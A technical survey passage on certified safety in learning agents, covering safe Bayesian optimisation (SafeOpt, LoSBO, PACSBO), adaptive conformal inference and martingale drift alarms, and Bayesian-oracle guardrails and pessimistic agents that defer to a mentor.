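Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on functions drawn from the same Gaussian process it used as its model, on film ratings, and on recorded muscle responses of rats to 126 configurations of spinal electrodes. SafeOpt very rarely chose an option below the threshold, while GP-UCB, which ignores safety, soon did. These results show that the method works when the model fits, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiments probably used a smaller multiplier than the one in the proof. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) inferred this in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* from the description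 in Sui and colleagues' paper.

### Multipliers of 2, 3 and 4

Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that had used a proven multiplier. Researchers had instead set it to 2, 3 or 4. Finding a good value by trial and error would be dangerous, because SafeOpt is meant for systems in which a single failed trial may wreck a robot or hurt a patient.

To see how often a multiplier of 2 fails, the team generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements from each. The regression used the correct kernel. On average, the interval failed to contain the whole function in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets.

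The standard deviation was 3,882, which is close to the largest possible for that average. This suggests that the interval failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. The test design helps explain this, because all the measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1, but the team checked the interval at inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the interval spans values from about −2 to 2 whatever the measurements are, while a function with a norm of 10 can reach values well outside it. The 27% figure therefore covers a wide range of inputs, including some that a cautious agent may never visit.

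The team also ran SafeOpt itself, which moves outwards from its data. On the worst of the 100 functions in the team's summary, 2,862 of 10,000 runs (about 29%) tried at least one unsafe input. The average over all 100 functions was about 4%. Each run had only 20 queries and a correct Lipschitz constant, so the failures came from the multiplier.

| Method | Runs that did not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
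|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Valid formula, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the function's maximum. The average of 4% may not reassure an engineer who has one system and doesn't know whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

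Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that most applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3. They accept that this may produce usefully cautious behaviour, but it often invalidates the guarantee.

### A valid multiplier and an unknown norm

As a first remedy, Fiedler and colleagues use a proven multiplier that a computer can evaluate. Their version, Real-β-SafeOpt (β is the usual symbol for the multiplier), replaces the maximal information gain in the usual bound with the information gain of the queries the agent made. The 5.5 in the steering example comes from this calculation. With the true norm and δ = 0.01, the algorithm had no violations in 10,000 runs on the function where the multiplier of 2 had failed 2,862 times.

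This leaves no good reason to guess the multiplier, but the formula still requires a value for B. When the team set the norm to 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the same function were unsafe, compared with the roughly 100 that the certificate would allow. The average rate over all 100 functions was 0.9%, just under the 1% limit, but that doesn't satisfy the certificate, because the theorem guarantees 99% safety for each function separately.

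Choosing a very large B is safe but can stop the agent from exploring. In the steering example, a B of 10 raises the multiplier to 13. The lower limit at setting 3 is then 46, so the robot can't certify any new setting without more drives. In the experiments, 30% of runs didn't start even when B equaled the true norm, and doubling B raised that share to 68%.

Measurements can raise the lower limit on the norm of f, but they cannot provide the upper limit that the certificate needs. For example, suppose the kernel value of any input with itself is 1, and a noise-free measurement shows that f is 1 at some input. The norm must then be at least 1. If f is 0 at a second input, the norm must be at least 2.3 when the kernel value between the two inputs is 0.9, and at least 7.1 when the inputs are closer together and the kernel value is 0.99.

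Prior knowledge doesn't help much either. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical limit on it in non-trivial cases. An engineer may know that a motor can't exceed a certain torque, but nobody has an intuition for whether the norm of a performance score is 3 or 30.

The kernel can be wrong too. The team reports safety violations when the algorithm assumed the function varied over distances four times as long as the true ones. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 application in which Wischnewski and colleagues traced safety violations to badly chosen kernel settings.

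### Safety from a slope limit alone

SafeOpt already assumes a Lipschitz constant, and Fiedler and colleagues noticed that this is nearly enough for safety. Their algorithm LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, assumes that the noise in any measurement is at most E. A setting x′ is then safe if, for some measurement y at a setting x,

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. If a drive at setting 4.6 scores 80 and the noise is at most 5 points, the true average there is at least 75. With L = 10, every setting up to 7.1 is safe.

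This guarantee is deterministic, so it holds every time, not just with high probability. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose which safe setting to try next. If its kernel, norm or multiplier is wrong, the search may be slow but not unsafe. Engineers can also adjust the multiplier during the run. In the team's experiments, LoSBO had no violations and the best final performance of any method in the table, though no theorem guarantees that it will explore well.

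LoSBO does not average repeated measurements to reduce the noise, so its margin depends on the largest possible error. If the noise could reach 30 points, a score of 80 at setting 4.6 would certify nothing beyond that setting. Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so a strict guarantee would require some other limit, such as the range of the sensor. A larger assumed noise limit E also prevents false alarms, in which a safe setting produces a measurement below the threshold, so the experiments set E to twice the true limit.

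The slope limit is harder to obtain. In the experiments, the team calculated the steepest slope from the function itself and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. Estimating the slope from trials is circular because the trials must already be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the limit from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation.

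The slope can be extreme where safety matters. For example, if a system's distance from its target is multiplied by a constant a at every step, then after 100 steps the distance shrinks to 0.003% of its starting value for a = 0.9 but grows to almost 14,000 times that value for a = 1.1. A score based on the final distance therefore changes sharply near a = 1, and a Lipschitz constant large enough to cover this change leaves the agent little room to explore elsewhere.

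LoSBO therefore drops the kernel and norm assumptions but keeps the Lipschitz constant, which data can't verify either. This is still an improvement, because engineers can at least discuss how fast a braking distance changes with speed. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) instead drops the Lipschitz constant and keeps the norm, the more obscure of the two assumptions. This works because a norm limit already restricts how much the function can change between two inputs. In the steering example, B = 2.5 limits the difference between settings 3 and 4.6 to 22 points, compared with 16 under the Lipschitz constant.

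SafeOpt and LoSBO search a grid, which becomes impractical with more than a few settings. With 50 values per setting, two settings give 2,500 combinations and five give more than 300 million. Fiedler and colleagues also developed LoS-GP-UCB, a version of LoSBO that doesn't use a grid and keeps the same safety guarantee.

### Estimating the norm from data

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) try to replace the guess for B with an estimate that improves during the run. Their algorithm generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements so far but vary freely elsewhere. Each function's norm is known, and the algorithm uses the average norm plus a margin for sampling error as its estimate of B. For three sets of measurements from functions with a true norm of 1, the estimate was 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

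The theorem assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real one. Whether this holds depends on how the engineer generates them, especially on the largest random coefficient allowed. The team acknowledges that one can construct functions for which the assumption fails. Under this assumption, the 2024 paper proved only that the norm estimate is high enough, not that the whole algorithm is safe.

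Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) provided the safety proof a year later in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, where they replaced the average with a high quantile. They generate 1,000 random functions and sort them by norm. With their settings, the algorithm can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the largest that remains. The certificate then guarantees, with 99% confidence, at least an 89% chance that the whole run is safe.

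This is close to the rank argument behind conformal prediction. The proof assumes that the norm of the real function is one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the random norms, and so is unlikely to rank near the top. But the real function comes from a robot or a chemical plant, not from the engineer's random number generator. The team acknowledges that this amounts to a prior belief about the function. The method therefore replaces an unverifiable assumption about a single number with one about how to generate functions. The new assumption may be easier to judge, since an engineer can plot the random functions and see whether they look plausible.

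In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low twice, well within the 10% that the settings allowed. Those functions came from a similar generator, so the test provides little evidence about real systems. Both teams also tuned the balancing controller of a real Furuta pendulum, an upright rod on a rotating arm. The 2024 version completed 15 trials without a failure, and the 2025 version completed 30. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. If every trial had a 2% chance of failing, 30 safe trials in a row would still happen 55% of the time.

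The 2025 algorithm also calculates separate norms for small regions around the data. Functions tend to be roughest where a system becomes unstable, so a limit on the norm can be much smaller if it ignores distant unsafe regions. In six simulated tasks with up to eight settings, the algorithm improved the controllers without violating the safety constraint. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when the assumed norm was small, and mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early when it was large.

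Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use the fact that as measurements become denser, the norm of the smoothest function through them rises towards the true norm. For kernels such as the Matérn family, the speed of this rise depends on how smooth the true function is. Their method fits a curve to the rise and extrapolates it. This requires the function to be somewhat smoother than the kernel demands, and it requires noise-free measurements at any points the user chooses. An engineer approximating a computationally intensive program can get such measurements, but a robot that has to discover which settings are safe can't.

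### Moving systems and tests on hardware

SafeOpt assumes that each trial starts fresh, so a bad choice affects only that trial. In a dynamical system, an action that is harmless now may lead to a state from which every later action is unsafe. In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues extended safe exploration to this setting. They modeled the system's dynamics with a Gaussian process and gradually enlarged the set of states from which its controller could provably return to the target.

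More recent methods build exploration into the planner. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) describes a planner that looks for the route with the greatest total model uncertainty, subject to safety constraints on every state and input along the route and on the end of the plan. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) starts from a rough linear model of the system and uses a Gaussian process to learn the difference between this model and the real behaviour while the system runs.

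Most hardware experience is still with controller tuning. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to flying robots, and Stenger and colleagues list later uses on rotating drives, pendulums and legged robots, as well as a Lipschitz-based method for steering cars. Some teams have combined safe exploration with models of systems that change over time, for example as parts wear out. Successful runs with a constant multiplier are evidence that the heuristic often works on machines like these, but they don't test the probability stated in the theorem, because Sui and colleagues analysed a different algorithm.

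## Adjusting the bound while the agent runs

The certificates for safe exploration fail if the system changes between trials. Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data arise. It widens the next prediction set when an outcome falls outside the current one, and narrows it slightly when the outcome falls inside. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for data streams that drift in unknown ways.

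### The update and its guarantee

The user picks a target miss rate α. At each step t the method builds an ordinary conformal set from recent scores, but with a working tolerance α(t) in place of α. When the outcome arrives, the working tolerance changes to

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)),

where error(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is here a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the tolerance by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If the tolerance drops below 0, the set contains every possible outcome. If it rises above 1, the set is empty.

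To prove the guarantee, add up the updates over T steps. The total change in the tolerance is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. Rearranging gives

miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1))/(γT).

The tolerance always stays between −γ and 1+γ, because each update is smaller than γ and moves the tolerance back whenever it is outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains everything, so the next prediction is a hit and the tolerance rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction is a miss and the tolerance falls. If the tolerance starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.005, the miss rate therefore differs from 10% by at most 0.905/(0.005 × 1,000) = 0.18 after 1,000 steps, and by at most 0.018 after 10,000.

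These figures cover errors in both directions. Only an excess of misses matters for safety, and the same equation gives a tighter limit on that excess. The tolerance can end at most 0.105 below its starting value, so the number of misses never exceeds a tenth of the steps by more than 0.105/0.005 = 21. The miss rate is therefore at most 12.1% after 1,000 steps, but it could be 40% after 70. The method's loss of coverage in the active learning experiments described earlier is thus consistent with a guarantee of this kind.

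The proof uses only arithmetic, so it holds for any sequence of data, including one that an opponent chooses or that the agent causes. If a narrow margin makes pedestrians behave less predictably, the misses increase and the margin widens again. The user must see the outcome after every step and have available a set that always contains the outcome, but doesn't need a likelihood ratio, a sensitivity constant or a kernel.

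Gibbs and Candès tested the method with a step size of 0.005 and a 90% coverage target. In forecasts of stock market volatility, a fixed tolerance lost coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive tolerance kept coverage close to 90% over rolling two-year windows. They chose to show four stocks on which the fixed tolerance clearly failed, but the adaptive one did well on all 12 they examined. They also predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed tolerance lost coverage when the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive one stayed near its target. The predictions did not affect the outcomes in either test, so the proof, not these experiments, supports using the method for agents that change their own data.

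### Why a long-run average is a weak certificate

Barber and Tibshirani call this guarantee weaker than those of other conformal methods, because coverage holds only on average over the stream. Failures can therefore cluster. Starting from a tolerance of 0.1, a delivery robot could fail on 23 trips in a row before its prediction set contained every outcome. If the trips had been getting steadily easier beforehand, the tolerance might have risen close to 1, and the robot could then fail more than 200 times in a row.

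A method can meet the guarantee without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) both describe such a predictor. For a 90% target, it outputs the set of all possible outcomes nine times, then the empty set once. A robot that relied on these predictions would stand still for nine steps and ignore pedestrians on the tenth. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that the right long-run frequency does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time.

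Adaptive conformal inference does use the data, but its coverage at single steps can also be poor. In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) studied a common variant that adjusts the score threshold directly. They proved that with a constant step size, coverage is 0 at infinitely many steps and 1 at infinitely many others, even when the cases are independent draws from one distribution. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, single-step coverage converges to the target on stable data, and the long-run guarantee still holds for every sequence. However, the threshold then adapts slowly when the data change late in the run, so they suggest returning to a larger step size after a shift.

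Some of this instability is unavoidable. Even a perfect predictor with exactly 90% coverage at every step has unlucky stretches, and after 10,000 steps its number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. The adaptive method above never exceeds its target by more than 21 misses, so it must sometimes widen its sets in response to chance alone. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that if the permitted deviation in the miss rate over T steps shrinks no faster than 1/√T, an algorithm can respect it on every sequence and still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction on independent data, up to a constant factor. If the deviation must shrink faster, coverage at individual steps must get worse. A constant step size makes it shrink like 1/T, the strictest rate the paper considers. The paper's algorithm uses split conformal prediction and overrides it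 only when the miss count would otherwise leave its permitted range.

The method's most serious drawback as a safety certificate is that it reacts only after a miss. It also cannot adjust the bound if the outcome stays hidden. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Gibbs and Candès listed delayed feedback as an open problem.

Strict tolerances make it hard to choose a step size. With a target of 0.001 and a step size of 0.005, the set contains every outcome for about 800 steps after the first miss. Reducing the step size to 0.00001 avoids this but permits 101 misses in a row. The method therefore suits errors that are frequent, minor and recoverable, such as a warehouse robot dropping a parcel or a shop ordering too little bread, but it is a poor basis for certifying that a car will rarely hit anyone.

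### Adjusting the agent's caution directly

Prediction sets can make a robot cautious about irrelevant things. If it badly mispredicts a pedestrian on the far side of a square, adaptive conformal inference enlarges all its sets, and the robot may find its path blocked. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip the sets and adjust the agent's behaviour. A single number λ sets how aggressively the agent acts, and after each step it changes to

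λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − loss(t)),

where ε is the target average loss and η is the step size. A loss above the target makes the agent more cautious.

The proof again adds up the updates, but a robot has no equivalent of a set that contains every outcome. Lekeufack and colleagues instead assume that the agent is "eventually safe". This means there is some setting λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens. The average loss after t steps is then at most

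ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

If λ starts 0.5 above the safe setting, with η = 0.05 and K = 10, the excess over ε is at most 20/t, or two percentage points after 1,000 steps. The assumption that a safe setting exists may fail for a robot in a dense crowd, where no behaviour is safe.

One experiment tested a robot planner on a video of pedestrians crossing a university campus. The planner penalised routes that came close to people, and the method adjusted the penalty so that the robot's average distance from the nearest person would be at least 2 metres. With the three largest step sizes, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A planner that used adaptive conformal sets took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every step size tested. In some cases its sets left no permissible route, so the robot stood still and pedestrians walked into it.

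The robot also collided when the new method used the smallest step size, even though its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, well above the target. The average can be large even if some encounters are very close. The pedestrians were recordings that couldn't react to the robot, so the experiment did not test a shift caused by the robot.

A simulated factory is a better match for the guarantee. A robot picked items from a conveyor belt, and the chance of a failed grasp rose with the belt's speed, to 20% at full speed. Meeting the target of 5% required about a quarter of full speed, but the controller wasn't given that speed. Over 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each, the controller kept the average failure rate within the target, and the robot picked about as many items as it did under a rule that was given the right speed.

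### Control barrier functions

*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) applies the same idea to control barrier functions. A barrier function is positive while the robot is at a safe distance and zero at the limit. At every moment, the controller must choose an action that keeps the function's value from falling too fast as it nears zero. If the controller can always find such an action, the robot never crosses the limit.

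The calculation depends on how the other agents, here pedestrians, are moving, which the robot can only predict. Huriot and Sibai therefore add a term λ to the constraint, and a negative λ makes it stricter. At regular intervals, the robot compares the constraint it used with the one it would have used had it known the pedestrians' true movements. The loss is the largest gap between the two over all nearby pedestrians and moments, rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative target for the loss makes the constraint stricter than the true one on average.

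They placed a virtual robot among recorded pedestrians in another campus scene.

| Target average loss | Measured average loss | Video frames in collision | Seconds to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.39 | 0 | 19.2 |
| −0.2 | −0.19 | 0 | 19.2 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 4 | 19.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 18.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 18 | 14.6 |
| No adjustment, predicted movements | – | 14 | 13.9 |
| No adjustment, true movements | – | 13 | 13.9 |

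The average loss was close to its target in every run, as the theorem predicts. But collisions didn't rise steadily with the target, and the robot collided even when it knew the true movements, because it couldn't match the speeds the controller commanded. Huriot and Sibai state that their bound on the average loss does not guarantee collision avoidance. *CoCoNav* (2026), a more recent controller for robots in crowds, has the same limitation. It adjusts its margins in response to both the latest and the accumulated forecast errors, but its guarantee also concerns the long-run miss rate.

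### Asking an expert for help

If a robot can hand control to a person when it is uncertain, that is better than standing still. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) developed ConformalDAgger in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*. It extends the DAgger algorithm by letting the robot decide when to ask for help. The algorithm puts an interval around each action the learned policy proposes and adjusts the interval according to whether it contains the expert's action. When the interval becomes too wide, the robot asks the expert to take over. After a batch of runs, the algorithm retrains the policy, as in DAgger.

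The expert doesn't comment on every step, so the method divides each correction by p, the probability of feedback at that step. With feedback on 20% of steps, each correction is five times as large, so the average adjustment is the same as with full feedback.

In a simulated task, a robot moved a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a different goal partway through the experiment. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps under expert control rose at once from about 20% to 60%. With EnsembleDAgger, which gives the expert control when several copies of the policy disagree, it stayed near 30%. At the worst point, EnsembleDAgger's intervals missed all the expert's actions, while ConformalDAgger's missed 40%. The copies had all learned the old goal, so they could agree and still be wrong. When the expert didn't change goals, the two methods performed similarly.

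Zhao and colleagues also trained a robot arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. When the expert changed from straight strokes to a zigzag, the arm requested more expert help, and after retraining it produced a clearer zigzag than it did with EnsembleDAgger.

The theorem has limited relevance to these results. Its proof averages over which steps receive feedback, so in an unlucky run the expert could stay silent for a long time, and the interval would not change however often it missed. The guarantee is also about the long run, while the simulated runs lasted at most 100 steps and the intervals started afresh in each one. Still, this is a good use of the method, because a miss only means that the robot and the expert disagreed about an action, and the robot can respond by asking the expert.

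### Alarms from conformal martingales

Engineers can leave a bound fixed and watch for evidence that it no longer holds, instead of adjusting it continually. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends conformal martingales for this purpose.

The method gives each new case a p-value, which is roughly the fraction of scores, including its own, that are at least as large as the new score. A small p-value means the prediction was unusually bad. If the cases are exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the p-values are independent of one another even though the method reuses old cases in every comparison. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the independence of the resulting errors "surprising and deep".

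A gambler can therefore test exchangeability by betting on the p-values. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each p-value p. A p-value of 0.1 increases the money by 40%, and one of 0.9 reduces it by 40%. If the cases are exchangeable, this is a fair game. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains that, by Ville's inequality, an engineer who raises an alarm when the money reaches 100 then has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

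The time to a true alarm depends on the size of the change and on how the gambler bets. Suppose a change spreads the p-values evenly between 0 and 0.5. The gambler's money then grows by about 24% per case and reaches 100 after about 21 cases. But before the change, the same bets typically lose 4% per case. If the change comes after 100 cases, the gambler has about 0.01 units left, and the delay doubles to about 42 cases. If it comes after 1,000 cases, the delay is about 230 cases.

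Better strategies hold some money back or switch between bets. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that one martingale detects a lasting change within a constant times √(T log b) cases, where T is the number of cases before the change and b is the alarm threshold, as T and b grow together. Quadrupling T alone doubles this limit. In simulations, *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) found average delays not much longer than those of the best detectors that know the distributions before and after the change.

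Engineers who monitor a system for years may accept occasional false alarms in return for faster detection. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure makes this trade-off by giving a new gambler 1 unit of money at every step and raising an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches c. The average time to a false alarm is then at least c cases. With c = 20,000 and one case per minute, that is about two weeks.

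### Discounting expected changes

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm over a harmless change. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis. If the share of young adults among its patients rises, and their risk is lower and easier to predict, the data change but the model doesn't need retraining. Their weighted martingale uses likelihood-ratio weights to adjust the p-values for changes in the inputs. An alarm then means that the weights are wrong or that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

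The system trains a classifier to estimate the weights as cases arrive. A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, determines when this starts. If both martingales rise, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to correct. If only the main one rises, the same kinds of patient probably now have different outcomes, perhaps because of a new microbe.

In a test on medical spending data, the team changed the mix of inputs after 500 of 3,000 cases. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though coverage stayed above 90%. The weighted martingale did not, and its prediction intervals became narrower.

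The team also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in the link between inputs and outcomes, with the chance of a false alarm limited to 1%. The weighted martingale needed an average of 116 cases for medical spending, 190 for bicycle rentals and 173 for superconductors. An earlier method that tracks the miss rate directly needed 537, 603 and 803. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, so discounting changes in the inputs did not noticeably slow detection.

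Even a delay of 116 cases may be too long. If the change raised the miss rate from 10% to 30%, about 35 predictions would miss before the alarm. The 1% guarantee covers only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the bound still holds.

When an agent updates its own policy, the updates may cause an ordinary martingale to raise an alarm. A weighted martingale could correct for the updates by using the known action probabilities that *Conformal Policy Control* relies on.

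However, the guarantee requires that a new case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. The first four versions of the *WATCH* paper left this condition out. Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with three observations, and the changes in their experiments satisfy it. A learner that retrains on all its data and ignores their order can also satisfy it. A robot usually can't if each step counts as a case, because its next position depends on where it is now.

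## Bayesian bounds that assume a true hypothesis instead of similar data

Bayesian bounds require one hypothesis on the agent's list to be true, but they don't require new data to resemble old data. Each hypothesis describes how the world works, has a prior weight, and predicts the next observation from the whole history of actions and observations. The bounds therefore still hold if a new observation depends on the order of earlier ones, unlike the weighted alarm in the previous section.

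### How the agent's choices cancel

Suppose the delivery robot considers two hypotheses about quick passes. Under A, 1% of them cause a violation, and under B, 20% do. The robot makes a quick pass, which it had a 0.3 probability of choosing, and no violation follows. The probability of this step is 0.3 × 0.99 under A and 0.3 × 0.80 under B. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gives the step, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so the 0.3 cancels. Any other probability of choosing the pass would cancel too, even if it depended on everything the robot had seen. The robot can therefore update the weights without knowing how probable its own actions were, whereas reweighting requires those probabilities.

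Now suppose A is true and both weights are 1/2, so 1 divided by A's weight is 2. After a safe pass, A's weight is 0.99/1.79 and its inverse is 1.81. After a violation, the weight is 0.01/0.21 and its inverse is 21. Since A is true, the average inverse after the next pass is

0.99 × 1.81 + 0.01 × 21 = 2,

the same as before. This works for any list. If hypothesis i has weight w_i and gives observation z the probability p_i(z), the inverse weight of the true hypothesis after z is

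(w_1 p_1(z) + w_2 p_2(z) + …) / (w_true p_true(z)).

Averaging over z means multiplying by p_true(z) and summing. The factor p_true(z) cancels, and the probabilities under each hypothesis sum to at most 1, so the average is at most 1/w_true.

The inverse weight therefore behaves like a gambler's wealth in fair or unfavourable games. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, the true hypothesis's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

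### Heeding every plausible hypothesis

If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,000 and δ = 0.01, its posterior weight stays at or above 1/100,000 forever with at least 99% probability. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but it can check every hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least 1/100,000 and use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. If that maximum is acceptable, so is the true probability of harm.

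This rule makes the agent very cautious at first. If the list contains 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, each starts with a weight 100 times the cut-off. The agent then rules out quick passes if they are dangerous under even one hypothesis, even if they are safe under the other 999.

This caution eases as data reduce the weight of wrong hypotheses. Suppose 1% of quick passes cause violations, and every hypothesis but one gives this rate. If the exception gives a rate of 20%, its weight typically falls below the cut-off after about 25 passes. This takes about 190 passes if the exception gives 5%, and about 1,500 if it gives 2%.

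However, a robot with a 10% limit can't make those first 25 passes itself, because it must take the 20% hypothesis into account until they have happened. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as old records or a person who steers the robot. If a hypothesis differs from the truth only about an action that nobody has tried, data on other actions can't distinguish the two.

### The Bayesian oracle

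Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used this argument in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to design a guardrail, a check that blocks a proposed action if it may be too risky. All their results assume that the list of hypotheses is countable and that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight.

The first results apply when observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two hypotheses on the list are identical. With probability 1, the weight of the true hypothesis tends to 1, and from some time N onwards it is the largest on the list. After N, the guardrail can pick the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, and the true probability of harm will be no higher than that hypothesis predicts. This is because the chosen hypothesis has at least as large a product as the true one but no larger a weight, so it must predict at least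 as much harm. But the theorem gives no value for N, so an engineer can't tell when the guarantee begins.

For dependent data, they prove two bounds that each hold for all times and all proposed actions at once, with probability at least 1−δ. The weaker one is

true probability of harm ≤ largest value of (weight × predicted harm) / (δ × prior weight of the truth).

In the example, this means multiplying by 100,000. If the leading hypothesis has a weight of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability one in a million, the bound is at least 9%. If it predicts harm with probability 1%, the bound is at least 900, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

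The stronger bound ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. If c is below δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, the true hypothesis stays in this set at all times, so the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives. The set is finite and contains every hypothesis with a weight of at least c, along with some with less weight.

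Bengio and colleagues show that a better proof could not permit a much higher cut-off in general. Suppose the true hypothesis gives the first observation a probability of 1%, its only rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,000, there is a 1% chance that its weight drops almost to 1/100,000 and stays there.

### The exploding bandit

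They tested the guardrails on an agent that chose among ten actions, each with ten features. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the reward, so there were 1,024 hypotheses, all with equal prior weight. A run ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a fixed limit, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each run had at most 25 actions, and they averaged the results over 10,000 runs.

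With a cut-off c close to 0, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With c close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent exploded often. Intermediate values performed much like a simpler guardrail that takes a weighted average of the predicted harm over all the hypotheses. In this experiment, 99% confidence requires c below 1/102,400, and the theorem gives no guarantee once c exceeds 1/1,024.

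In a separate test without guardrails, large values of c still gave estimates that were high enough far more often than the theorem requires. This overall rate was misleading because it came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true explosion probability of 50%, the estimates were usually too low.

Even a guardrail given the true hypothesis failed to prevent explosions in many runs when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions in a row at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

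### Pessimistic agents that ask for help

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a cautious agent with a mentor who can choose actions for it. The agent takes hypotheses about the world, from the highest weight down, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these hypotheses.

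To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to their weights. The mentor acts if, under these hypotheses, following the mentor would beat the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin. The mentor also acts if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

Their main safety theorem covers any event E that a computer can recognise within chosen limits on time and memory. The list must contain every model of the world that a computer can run within corresponding limits, including the true one, and true rewards must always exceed some positive number. Let v be the prior weight of a "doom" hypothesis that matches the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. With probability at least

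1 − (1−β)/v,

the agent never causes E for the first time. If E ever happens, it first happens on an action that the mentor chose.

In the proof, the true hypothesis and the doom hypothesis make identical predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights can't change before then. As long as the true hypothesis keeps enough weight, the agent must also consider the doom hypothesis. Any policy that immediately causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or asks the mentor. The engineers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

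This protection requires extreme pessimism. If v is one in a million, 99% confidence requires β = 0.99999999. Experience without E never weakens the doom hypothesis, but the mentor can refute it by causing E and receiving an ordinary reward. The agent may therefore avoid a harmless new event until the mentor has caused it first.

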